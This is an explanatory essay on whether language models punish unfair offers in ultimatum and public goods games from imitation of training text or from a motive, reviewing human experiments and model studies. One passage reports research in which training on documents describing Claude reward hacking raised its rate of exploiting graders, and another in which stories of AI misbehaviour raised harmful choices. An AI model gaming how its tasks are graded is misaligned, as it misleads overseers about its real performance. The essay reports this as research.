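# Imitation or motive: why language models punish unfairness in economic games

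## The human punishment experiments and how language models learn about them

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's payoff. Economists study it in laboratory games that strangers play anonymously for real money, and they have found it repeatedly since the early 1980s. Many people will pay to punish someone who made them an unfair offer or who benefited from a group's efforts without contributing, even when they gain nothing by it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes do the same when a researcher describes one of these games in writing.

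Language models may punish unfairness for at least two reasons. Some state inside the model may steer it towards punishing, roughly as anger or a taste for equality might steer a person. Or the model may be copying, since its training text includes some forty years of writing about these games and how people play them. Researchers compare the models' behavior with the results of the human experiments, but those results are also part of what the models learned from.

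### The ultimatum game

Two strangers have a sum of money to divide, say $10. One, the proposer, suggests a split. The other, the responder, either accepts it, and both take their shares, or rejects it, and both get nothing.

A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it would leave her with nothing. A proposer who knows this, and who also cares only about money, offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, because it works out the last move first and uses it to predict the earlier one.

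People play quite differently. Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 1982 with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4% and a mean rejection rate of 16.2%.

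That 16% rejection rate is low partly because proposers seldom make the offers that responders are most likely to reject. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that rejection falls as the offered share rises, but they used one average per experiment, so they could not give a separate rate for each size of offer. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017), a later meta-analysis with 96 ultimatum results, cites earlier reviews for the rule that most responders reject offers of 20% or less. In a comparison of American students with Kenyan farmers, presented in the online textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* from CORE Econ, nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero, and almost half of the farmers rejected 30%. In *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade from 2,000 classroom experiments*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020) found a small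 jump in acceptance at an exactly equal split, which responders also accept faster than a slightly unequal one.

In the pooled data, responders rejected offers less often when more money was at stake, but raising the whole sum by 48% reduced rejections only as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant regional differences in offers, but they did find that responders in Asia rejected offers more often than those in the United States.

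*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against changing strangers. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and more likely to reject low ones. The increase in rejections of low offers is hard to explain if rejection is a beginner's mistake, because people should reject less often as they learn that refusing costs them money.

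### The public goods game and its punishment stage

In the ultimatum game there is one offer and one person to blame for it. The public goods game deals with unfairness inside a group. In its most common version four players each receive 20 tokens, and each decides privately how many to put into a shared pot. For every token in the pot, each of the four players earns 0.4 tokens, whether or not they put anything in. A player's payoff is therefore:

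payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four)

Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to that player, a net loss of 0.6, so a player always earns more by contributing less, whatever the others do. But the group as a whole receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 for each token contributed. Each player ends with 20 tokens if everyone keeps everything and 32 if everyone contributes everything. If three players contribute all 20 and the fourth, the free rider, contributes nothing, the three contributors end with 24 each and the free rider ends with 44.

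In public goods experiments without punishment, cooperation usually starts at a moderate level and then declines. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 such experiments in which early contributions averaged 40 to 60% of the endowment, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but slightly less than the others, so contributions fall from round to round.

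In the punishment stage, which follows the contributions, players see what each group member contributed and can spend tokens to reduce others' earnings. If everyone cared only about money, this stage would change nothing. Nobody would pay to punish in the last round, because there would be no later round in which to earn the money back. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat of punishment would not be credible in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

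Fehr and Gächter tested this with 112 students, none of them from economics, and published the results in the *American Economic Review* in 2000. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's income from that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and the price rose to a total of 30 tokens for ten points. Punishing a free rider who had 44 tokens with one point therefore cost 1 token and removed 4.4. The instructions avoided loaded language by calling the pot a "project" and punishing "assigning points".

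In one version, the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so almost nobody met the same people twice in a row. Contributions over ten rounds averaged 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it, and in the last round they averaged 1.9 and 12.3. In the other version, the same four people stayed together, and the ten-round averages were 7.5 and 17.0. In the final round with punishment, 82.5% of these players contributed everything they had, whereas 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's average, the more punishment points they received. Players in stable groups who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points, which removed about two thirds of their income from the round.

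People's contributions show that they expected this. In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced it, before anyone could have been punished.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Punishment was priced more simply, at 1 token for every 3 removed from another player, and groups stayed together for ten rounds. The punishment stage raised contributions in 11 of the cities, though in some the increase was only weakly statistically significant. It made no significant difference in the other five. The table gives average contributions, out of 20, for seven of the cities.

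| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The problem in the lower rows was that people also punished cooperators. Herrmann and colleagues call it antisocial punishment when a player assigns points to someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It occurred in every city but was rare in Boston and Melbourne. In some other cities, people punished high contributors about as harshly as free riders. Across the 16 cities, more antisocial punishment went with lower average contributions (a correlation of −0.90). Antisocial punishment was also harsher in societies with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion and fare dodging.

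### Why people punish

Economists and psychologists have proposed several motives, and a single act of punishment usually fits more than one of them.

Inequity aversion is a preference for smaller gaps between one's own payoff and other people's. Spite is a preference for lowering another player's payoff, whatever this does to the gap. Anger at unkind intentions depends on what the other person meant, so it should be weaker when a lottery, rather than a greedy proposer, produced the low offer. Economists usually model this anger as reciprocity, which means returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm. Concern for reputation is long-run self-interest, because someone who punishes now may be treated better later.

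When a responder rejects an offer of $2 out of $10, the rejection alone doesn't show her motive. She may dislike inequality and want to close the $6 gap between her share and the proposer's, or she may be spiteful and want the proposer to lose $8. She may also be responding to an insult, or hoping for a better offer if the two meet again.

Some experiments narrow the possible explanations for punishment. In Fehr and Gächter's study, people punished even though random regrouping left them very little chance to build a reputation. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger and a strong dislike of being the "sucker" who cooperates while others do not. Cooper and Dutcher found that reciprocity models fit the way responders change with experience better than models in which people care only about the final distribution. Inequality also seems to matter by itself, since *Egalitarian motives in humans*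 (2007) reports that people pay to raise and lower others' incomes even in a game with no cooperation to reinforce.

An aversion to inequality should discourage antisocial punishment, because a player who contributed more than the punisher has kept less and is already poorer in that round. Paying 1 to take 3 from that player widens the gap. Spite or revenge could explain it. There is direct evidence for revenge, since Herrmann and colleagues found that the more punishment people had received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they handed out in the next. They also suggest two other motives, a taste for dominance and resentment of do-gooders who make others look bad.

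### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put inequity aversion into a formula in 1999, and it has become the standard way to turn a rejection into a number. For two players, let *x* be one's own payoff and *y* the other player's. The value of an outcome is:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The first term represents self-interest. The second subtracts a penalty for being behind, weighted by α, and the third subtracts one for being ahead, weighted by β. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, below 1, and no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead.

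The rejection rule for the ultimatum game follows in a few lines. Let the sum be 1 and let the responder's share be *s*, with *s* below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s. Then:

- accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s);
- rejecting is worth 0, because both players get nothing and there is no gap;
- so she rejects when s − α(1 − 2s) < 0, which rearranges to s < α / (1 + 2α).

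The right-hand side is her minimum acceptable share, the smallest share she would take. When α = 0, it is zero, and she behaves like the textbook money maximiser. It rises to 0.5 / 2 = 25% when α = 0.5 and to a third when α = 1. It stays below one half however large α is, so under this formula she never rejects an equal split or anything better. Experimenters have seen people in some places refuse offers of more than half, and those refusals need another explanation.

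We can also use the rule to infer α from a rejection. If inequity aversion drives a Kenyan farmer who rejects 30%, his α must be above 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. But the formula doesn't establish that motive, because it assigns an α to any responder with a threshold below one half, including one who acted from anger or spite.

For the public goods game, the formula averages the gaps over the other players. In the earlier example, the three contributors have 24 tokens each and the free rider has 44. If one contributor pays 1 token to remove 3 from the free rider, the gap between them shrinks by 2, but she falls 1 token behind each of the other two contributors. Her total disadvantage is unchanged and she is a token poorer, so by this formula she should not punish alone, however large her α. If the other two each buy one punishment point, joining them raises her utility when α + β exceeds 1.5.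 Inequity aversion can therefore support punishment in groups, but at this price it requires a strong aversion to inequality and some confidence that others will also punish.

### What a language model learns from

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text. They split a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | text so far) over the whole body of text.

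This training produces a base model, which only continues text. Suppose the text so far is a lecture that explains the ultimatum game and ends with "most responders faced with an offer of 10% will". A good predictor gives "reject" a high probability, because that is how such lectures continue. The model is trained in the same way on a participant's own account of the game or a novel about a family feud.

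Two further stages usually turn a base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it on examples of requests and good answers, again by prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them (often one that imitates human judgements, or a program that checks whether a solution is correct), and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Both stages start from the base model's parameters, so what it learned about economic games is likely to remain available, although the later training may well change how it plays. When a researcher asks the finished model to act as responder, it writes its decision, "accept" or "reject", one token at a time, as it does any other text.

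Many kinds of writing about these games are easy to find online. The CORE Econ unit explains the ultimatum game to students, describes who rejected which offers, and then asks a multiple-choice question. Joseph Tao-yi Wang, a co-author of the classroom study, has posted lecture slides about the results of Lin and colleagues. The index EconPapers lists 1,919 citations of Fehr and Gächter's 2000 journal article, and many of the citing papers presumably repeat its main finding in a sentence or two. Forum users argue about what role evolution plays in how people behave in these games. A broad sample of the web would very likely include some of this writing, although these examples don't prove that a particular model trained on a particular page.

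The record is also uneven across countries. Of the 75 ultimatum results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, 28 came from the United States. Most of the early research on punishment in public goods games came from places where people mainly punish free riders, and Herrmann and colleagues note that punishment had always raised cooperation in comparable earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe. A model that reproduced the most frequent account would probably reject low offers and fine free riders, but would rarely punish a generous player as some students in Athens or Muscat did.

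## How training text could produce punishing play, and what a motive would add

Imitation here means making a choice because people in the training text made or described such choices. A model that rejects $2 out of $10 might be repeating a sentence it has nearly memorised, or it might have learned from thousands of stories how people behave when someone cheats them. Experimenters need to tell these apart because a change to the game can prevent one kind of imitation but not another.

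### Five routes from text to punishment

The most literal way training text could produce punishing play is through recall of particular documents. The training data might include, for example, the instructions for a famous experiment or an abstract with its results, probably in many copies. Training raises the probability of the exact words that followed, so when a researcher pastes the same instructions into a prompt, the model tends to continue with the published answer, such as a rejection at the usual threshold or the usual number of punishment points. Because recall depends on a match between the prompt and the document, it may survive small edits but should fail when the story and numbers are new. It also can't produce punishment in a game that nobody has written about.

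Script retrieval is a looser process, in which a model recognises a type of experiment and produces its well-known result without recalling exact wording. Hundreds of descriptions of the ultimatum game share the same features, such as two strangers and a single offer. Training links those features to the result the descriptions report, so a prompt with enough of the features can produce "reject" even if none of its sentences match any document.

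A few words may be enough to trigger punishing play. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) treats instructions such as "Let's think step by step" as cues that work through associations in the training data as well as through their meaning. As a first example of how such associations can shape an instruction's effect, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in training. The paper is about reasoning rather than games, but "proposer" and "responder" could plausibly act as similar cues.

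A third route is a general tendency learned from writing about unfairness, most of which has nothing to do with economics. Novels, court reports and forum quarrels about shared rent are full of people who get cheated and retaliate, often with the narrator's approval. No single document matters much, but to predict all this text well, a model has to represent that unfair treatment makes retaliation likely. That representation can then raise the probability of "reject" whenever a prompt describes a stingy offer. The resulting behavior should appear in many kinds of situations and depend on how unfair each one sounds.

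A motive learned from stories about revenge may be weaker than a script learned from textbook accounts of the ultimatum game. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied how deeply models believe facts that researchers implant through invented documents. It found that direct statements and consistency with the invented world mattered more than realism. Textbook accounts of the game are direct and mostly agree, while stories about revenge are much less consistent, since many of them praise forgiveness.

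A model can also punish because it is playing a character who would. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a base model that continued a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To write a sensible continuation, the model had to keep track of what each of them wanted. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users meet in a chatbot. In an economic game, then, the prompt suggests who is playing, and the model writes what that person would do, such as rejecting the $2 if the player is a proud trader or accepting it if the player is a patient monk.

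The last route to punishing play is through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Even if very few of the example answers and ratings in these stages concern economic games, they teach general habits, such as being even-handed, avoiding harm or working out payoffs step by step. A habit of avoiding harm should reduce punishment, while a habit of speaking up for fairness could increase it. A model that has learned to calculate payoffs may accept $2 because it is more than nothing.

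Reinforcement learning after pretraining need not create new behavior. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports that it can improve performance by giving more weight to short cues that already trigger reasoning in the base model. It could strengthen a weak tendency to punish in the same way. Developers also reward different behavior, which may be one reason models differ. Leng and Yuan (2023) compared eight models in economic games in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*. The more capable GPT and Mistral models gave less self-interested responses than the less capable ones, but the trend was reversed in Meta's LLaMA family.

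### What a motive would add

In these experiments, a motive is an internal state that steers choices towards an outcome, holds across changes of wording, and responds to whether the act achieves the outcome and what it costs. A reliable habit of punishing is not enough, because the punishing has to depend on what it brings about. The definition does not require feelings or consciousness.

A small change to the ultimatum game distinguishes imitation from motive. In the changed version, a responder who rejects $2 out of $10 still gets nothing, but the proposer keeps the $8. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, where α measures how much the responder dislikes being behind, accepting is worth 2 − 6α because she is $6 behind, and rejecting is worth −8α because she is $8 behind. Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, which is positive for every α and grows as α rises. A spiteful responder should also accept, since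 rejecting no longer lowers the proposer's payoff. A model that follows the script for "low offer in an ultimatum game" will still reject.

The table sets out how punishing play should change under each explanation. The entries are expectations, and some are firmer than others.

| Source of the punishing | Game disguised | Payoffs altered | Persona changed | Punishment dearer | Punishment useless |
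|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Stops | Published answer, if the wording stays close | Little change | No change | Continues |
| Script retrieval | Stops if the disguise hides the type of game | Well-known result, even where it no longer fits | Little change | Little change | Continues |
| Absorbed tendency | Continues if the story still sounds unfair | Follows how unfair the story sounds | Some change | Falls somewhat | Often continues |
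| Character | Continues if the character stays the same | Follows what the character would do | Large change | Depends on the character | Depends on the character |
| Trained habits | Continues | Depends on what training rewarded | Some change | Falls if training rewarded calculation | Stops if training rewarded calculation |
| Motive | Continues | Follows whether punishing still brings about the outcome | Little change | Falls gradually | Stops |

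Whether rejecting an offer is useless depends on what the player wants. In the altered game above, rejecting does nothing for someone who wants a smaller gap or a poorer proposer. But someone who rejects to protest an insulting offer still gets what she wants, as long as the proposer learns of it. A model that keeps rejecting in that game could be following a script or acting on a motive the experimenter didn't consider, so the experimenter has to name the motive before testing for it.

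The persona column is also open to dispute. If a model stops punishing when the prompt assigns it a different character, it may have had no motive, or the motive may have belonged to the earlier character. Persona experiments can show how much punishment changes with the character, but not which of these descriptions is correct.

### Why a rejected low offer is weak evidence

The canonical game, with its usual wording and numbers, does not appear among the columns of the table, because nearly every row agrees on it. Bayes' rule shows how little one can learn from it. Take two hypotheses: a motive as defined above is at work, or imitation is enough and there is no such motive. The rule is:

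odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if motive) / P(evidence if imitation)

Suppose a model with a motive would reject a 20% offer with probability 0.8, and a model that merely imitates would reject it with probability 0.7, because it was trained on text saying that most people do. These numbers are only illustrations. A rejection is then about 1.14 times as likely (0.8 / 0.7) if the model has a motive. After seeing a rejection, someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would move from 50% to about 53% in favour of a motive, and someone who started at 20% would move to about 22%.

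Asking a model the same question a thousand times measures its rejection rate precisely, but does little to show whether imitation or a motive produces the rejections, because both hypotheses allow for a high rate. A thousand answers from one model to one prompt are also not a thousand independent tests.

The altered game is far more informative. Suppose a model with a motive to reduce inequality or to harm the proposer would reject with probability 0.1, because rejecting now achieves neither, and an imitating model would reject with probability 0.6. Starting again from even odds, a rejection lowers the probability of a motive from 50% to about 14%. An acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 and raises the probability to 69%. Readers should still be cautious about the 69%, since a model with a habit of calculating payoffs would accept as well. But such a model would probably have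 accepted the $2 in the canonical game too, so rejecting there and accepting here together favour a motive.

Matching results are also hard to interpret when researchers use models as stand-ins for human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists memorisation among the threats to treating models and people as interchangeable. It cites work by Cui and colleagues on 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a model shows an effect whether or not people do, its agreement with human results is little evidence of how it produced them.

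### When a description becomes behavior

The figure of 0.7 for imitation is based on the assumption that models turn descriptions of choices into choices of their own. Several recent experiments tested this.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) put the descriptions in the prompt. They told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about a country with two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. In one version, people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the fixed sum was 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it only if it came in the currency people had preferred. When it was 5, half the expected winnings from the lottery, 17.0% still did so.

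In the second study, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This does not show that they preferred Tenits, since anyone who values the two equally would take the larger amount. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and ChatGPT-4o interpreted the choices as a sign of people's preferences in every answer. Models can apparently copy a choice without correctly understanding the reason for it. This matters for punishment because a rejection does not reveal its motive either.

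The other two studies dealt with loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about an invented experiment in which people avoided risky coin tosses, and about 0.94 times as heavily after reading about people who sought such bets. Whether the invented experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made almost no difference.

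In the last study, the models read real abstracts. ChatGPT's loss aversion was 1.09 without an abstract. It rose to 1.79 when ChatGPT read the abstract of a meta-analysis that puts human loss aversion at 1.96, and fell to 1.04 with one that finds almost none (1.07). Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies, even when they describe the behavior as a bias. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so copying was close to following an instruction. The invented experiment is better evidence because it came without that instruction.

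In the currency studies, the models copied people less when copying cost more. When ChatGPT answered for all the coin-toss lotteries at once, instead of one after another, the description changed its choices only where copying was free. Imitation can therefore respond to cost too, so if a model punishes less when punishment costs more, that alone doesn't show it has a motive.

A model reads a prompt just before it answers, though, whereas it read most of the literature on economic games months earlier, in training. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether descriptions of a behavior read in training can affect what a model does later. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing it as intended. The researchers wrote two sets of documents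 about Claude, Anthropic's own model. In one set Claude often reward hacks and in the other it never does, but neither set contains an example of the behavior. The largest model they tested reward hacked in 4.7% of cases before this training, in 9.1% after the first set and in 3.5% after the second. One of the smaller models did not reward hack more after the first set, and another did not reward hack less after the second. More realistic later training greatly reduced the effects and removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behavior. The researchers call the work preliminary.

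In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They varied about 1% of the training text, adding stories of AI systems behaving well, stories of them behaving badly, or neither. They then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action. The ordinary model, with no added stories, chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 51% for the model with stories of bad behavior and 9% for the model with stories of good behavior. On scenarios that none of the added documents covered, the bad stories made no difference (40% either way), while the good ones cut the rate to 6%. After identical further training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good stories chose the harmful action in 9% of cases and the ordinary one in 34%.

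Descriptions of an AI model are a special case, because the model later plays the part that the documents describe. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, come closer to the case of writing about the ultimatum game, because their documents also describe people. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on matched sets of documents about people who use chatbots. In one set these users mostly helped others, and in the other they mostly exploited others. The copies then played a trust game, in which the model can send any part of $10 to another player, the amount triples on the way, and the other player may send some back.

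After seeing ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the copy trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The copy trained on helpful users sent $4.3 to the person and $5.4 to the device, a much smaller difference. The first copy seems to have reacted to intentions, since a random device has none. However, it had not punished anyone. A selfish player would also send nothing to a person who keeps everything. A second model, OLMo, also sent more to the device than to the person after the exploitative record, whichever training it had received.

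Another reason not to attribute these choices to one coherent attitude is that training changed how much the model sent without changing the expected return that would justify the difference. With a record of ten generous exchanges, the copy trained on exploitative users sent $3.7 to a chatbot user, and the other copy sent about $8.6. When Kumar and colleagues asked how much each copy expected back, the answers were almost the same, $14.9 and $15.2.

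In a simulated fishery, the same training produced simple imitation. Five players share a lake, and the stock survives if each takes 10 tons in the first month. The copy of the model trained on documents about exploitative users became a free rider like them. It took 23.3 tons on average, and none of the 15 groups with one such player kept its fish for the full twelve months.

Training on text about everyday life can also change how a model responds to an unfavourable split in a game. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on 343 short reactions each to everyday events such as a late bus. Each model's reactions were all written from one belief about oneself, for instance that one is incapable or worthless. On kinds of questions that the training had not included, the models chose the reply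 that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. In another task, models trained on positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often than models trained on negative ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences as the thoughts of another person, called Sam. This produced a shift of 16.5 points in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 22.0 when the sentences were the model's own replies. Text about what other people think and feel therefore also affects a model's own choices, though less strongly, and most human punishers in training text appear in this form.

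None of these experiments trained a model on accounts of costly punishment and then measured how much it punished. Together they make it likely that such training would have an effect. They also suggest that the size of the effect would depend on the model and on what developers did afterwards.

### "It was learned from text, so it is not a motive"

Many readers will feel that this evidence already settles the matter. If the punishing came out of the training text, there seems to be nothing left for a motive to explain. Spelled out, the argument runs:

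1. Language models punish unfairness only because their training text contains people who punish it and people who write about that.
2. A behavior that a system acquires from other people's text is a copy of their behavior.
3. A copy of someone else's behavior does not come from a motive of one's own.
4. So when a language model punishes unfairness, it has no motive for doing so.

The first premise is plausible, but the "only" is less certain. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model wrote itself, and a habit formed that way need not come from anyone's text.

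The argument's main problem is its second premise, which infers how a behavior works now from where it came from. People learn about fairness from others too. Herrmann and colleagues compared students in 16 cities and found that they punished quite differently in the same game, and that the differences correlated with local norms and the rule of law. The correlation doesn't prove that the students learned their habits from the people around them, but they very likely learned some of them that way, and nobody concludes from this that students who punish have no motive.

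How someone learned a behavior also doesn't settle what they now use it for. A woman may have learned to haggle by watching her mother in the market. If she haggles only where the seller can lower the price, she does it to pay less, even if she once copied her mother's every gesture. The third premise is therefore true of copying that continues regardless of results, but not of behavior that began as copying and now depends on what it achieves.

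Defenders of the argument can answer that people, unlike models, have something at stake. A child who gets fewer sweets than her brother is worse off regardless of what she has been taught about fair shares, and the norm she learns attaches to something she already wanted. A model receives no dollars, and nothing in learning to predict text made losing dollars bad for it. This difference doesn't rescue the second premise, because the working definition depends on steering and responsiveness, not on having something at stake. But it does make a motive less likely from the start. Training rewards predicting the right next word, and in a canonical game a shallow script does this as reliably as a state that keeps track of consequences.

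Philosophers disagree about whether such a state, if a model had one, would count as a motive. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot plays a part, and that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". On this view, a model that rejects an unfair offer would be playing a character who minds unfairness. They concede that the line between acting and pretending to act starts to blur when the role-play has real effects, for example when the system can send email.

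Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind. If so, a model that writes "I reject this because it is unfair" has not given a reason, however apt the words look.

Out of caution, Leng and Yuan use "reciprocity" and "self-interest" only as labels for regularities that come from training data and later training. In their experiments, a model tended to choose generously when it had first written about fairness, and selfishly when it had written about self-interest. The written reason may well influence the decision, because a model's earlier words are part of the input for its later ones. But people's accounts of these games pair the same reasons with the same choices, so imitation would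 also produce this pattern.

Other accounts of motive require less. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes an intentional action as one done for a reason, and points out that if people produced outputs like those of a language model, we would take them to be acting intentionally. He asks whether the same holds for the model. Interpretationists answer such questions by looking at the overall pattern of behavior. On their view, a system has a desire if attributing that desire to it makes good sense of what it does across many situations, and no particular internal component has to correspond to the desire. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that interpretationists may hold that language models have attitudes such as desires. They add that the view does not require consciousness or intelligence,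 and allows even very simple creatures to have attitudes.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models have internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends modest attributions of mental states to language models and finds that the usual debunking arguments tend to be circular. The argument from training text is circular too if its second premise just assumes that learned behavior is mere copying.

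Some researchers attribute mental states to the character but not to the model. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) calls this realism about characters, and contrasts it with the view that characters are an illusion. Marks and colleagues also find it sensible to speak of the Assistant's goals and values, but are wary of saying the same about the program that simulates it. They leave open whether that program has aims of its own or is more like an operating system that just runs the character.

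Much of this disagreement makes no difference to what a model does in a game. Suppose the Assistant rejects low offers however the game is presented, but stops when rejecting them achieves nothing. A realist would say that the character has a motive, and Shanahan and colleagues would say that the model is playing a character who has one, but both would expect the same choices. Experiments can show whether something in the system functions as a motive, though the evidence so far is incomplete.

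Wu and colleagues used the answers to 12 questions to estimate the direction in which their training had shifted a model's internal activity. Adding that direction to a model without that training moved its answers to other kinds of questions towards the trained belief. The largest effects were 30 to 60% of those of the training itself. In models that had gone through the training, 44 to 88% of the shift remained when the researchers removed the original instructions or replaced them with those of a standard assistant. A learned state can therefore steer choices and survive a change of setting. But this one steered the models towards a kind of reply rather than an outcome, largely regardless of the situation in the question. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained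 belief over the others.

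## How closely models match the human record

Either imitation or a motive could explain humanlike punishment, but not every language model punishes like a human. Some punish much as people do in one game but not in another, and a few would accept almost any offer.

### The first comparisons with people

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tested five GPT models, all older than ChatGPT, on the ultimatum game. Each prompt described a named proposer, such as Mr. Wagner, who offers part of $10 to a named responder, such as Ms. Huang. The prompt ended with the words "Ms. Huang decides to", and the researchers measured how likely the model was to continue with "accept" rather than "reject". They did this for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, with 10,000 pairs of names.

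The largest model came close to the human results. It almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted offers of $0 or $1. The smaller models were about as likely to accept a stingy offer as a fair one.

The prompt asked what Ms. Huang would do, and larger models are better at predicting text, including text about this game, so their results don't show that they care more about fairness. Aher and colleagues write that the models had almost certainly seen descriptions of the classic experiments in training. They invented new material to get around this for the other three experiments in their study, but not for the ultimatum game.

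The names also mattered. A man offered $2 by a woman accepted 60% of the time, while a woman offered $2 by a man accepted 20% of the time. The money is the same, so a fixed dislike of unequal payoffs can't explain the difference. The model seems to have been predicting how particular characters would behave. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, a later study that gave models personalities, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) interpret such patterns as "prompt-driven regularities rather than genuine motivational processes".

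### What six newer models say they would accept

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) left out the names and personalities. They asked six models for the lowest share of $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 that a responder would or should accept. The proposer was either a person or another AI, and the model answered either for itself or as an adviser to a human responder. Araujo and Uhlig ran each of these 16 combinations 50 times, or 100 times in an early batch, and threw out incomplete or inconsistent answers. They also had the models play as proposers.

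| Model | Average minimum acceptable share | Average offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 11.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 32 billion | 16.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 36.3% | 67.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 46.7% | 62.3% |

People offer slightly more than 40% on average, and Araujo and Uhlig use 25% as a reasonable estimate of the smallest share a person will accept. DeepSeek's minimum is closest to that estimate. GPT-5 mini would accept about two cents out of $10, while Mistral's minimum is nearly half. The two smallest models have the highest minimums, so humanlike rejection doesn't simply increase with model size, although the older GPT results might suggest that it does.

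Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In "Spock mode" a model maximises its payoff, so it offers almost nothing and accepts almost any offer. In "human mode" it offers a fair share and rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode", which they saw mainly in proposers, it gives away much more than half. The same model can switch between patterns: the larger Llama offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself, but advised a human proposer to offer an AI only about 20%.

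The models' altruistic offers may have little to do with altruism. Their written explanations mostly describe rejection as the danger to avoid, and one from Mistral gives this as the reason for keeping $1 and offering $9. In the revised version for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that these offers reflect the risk of rejection.

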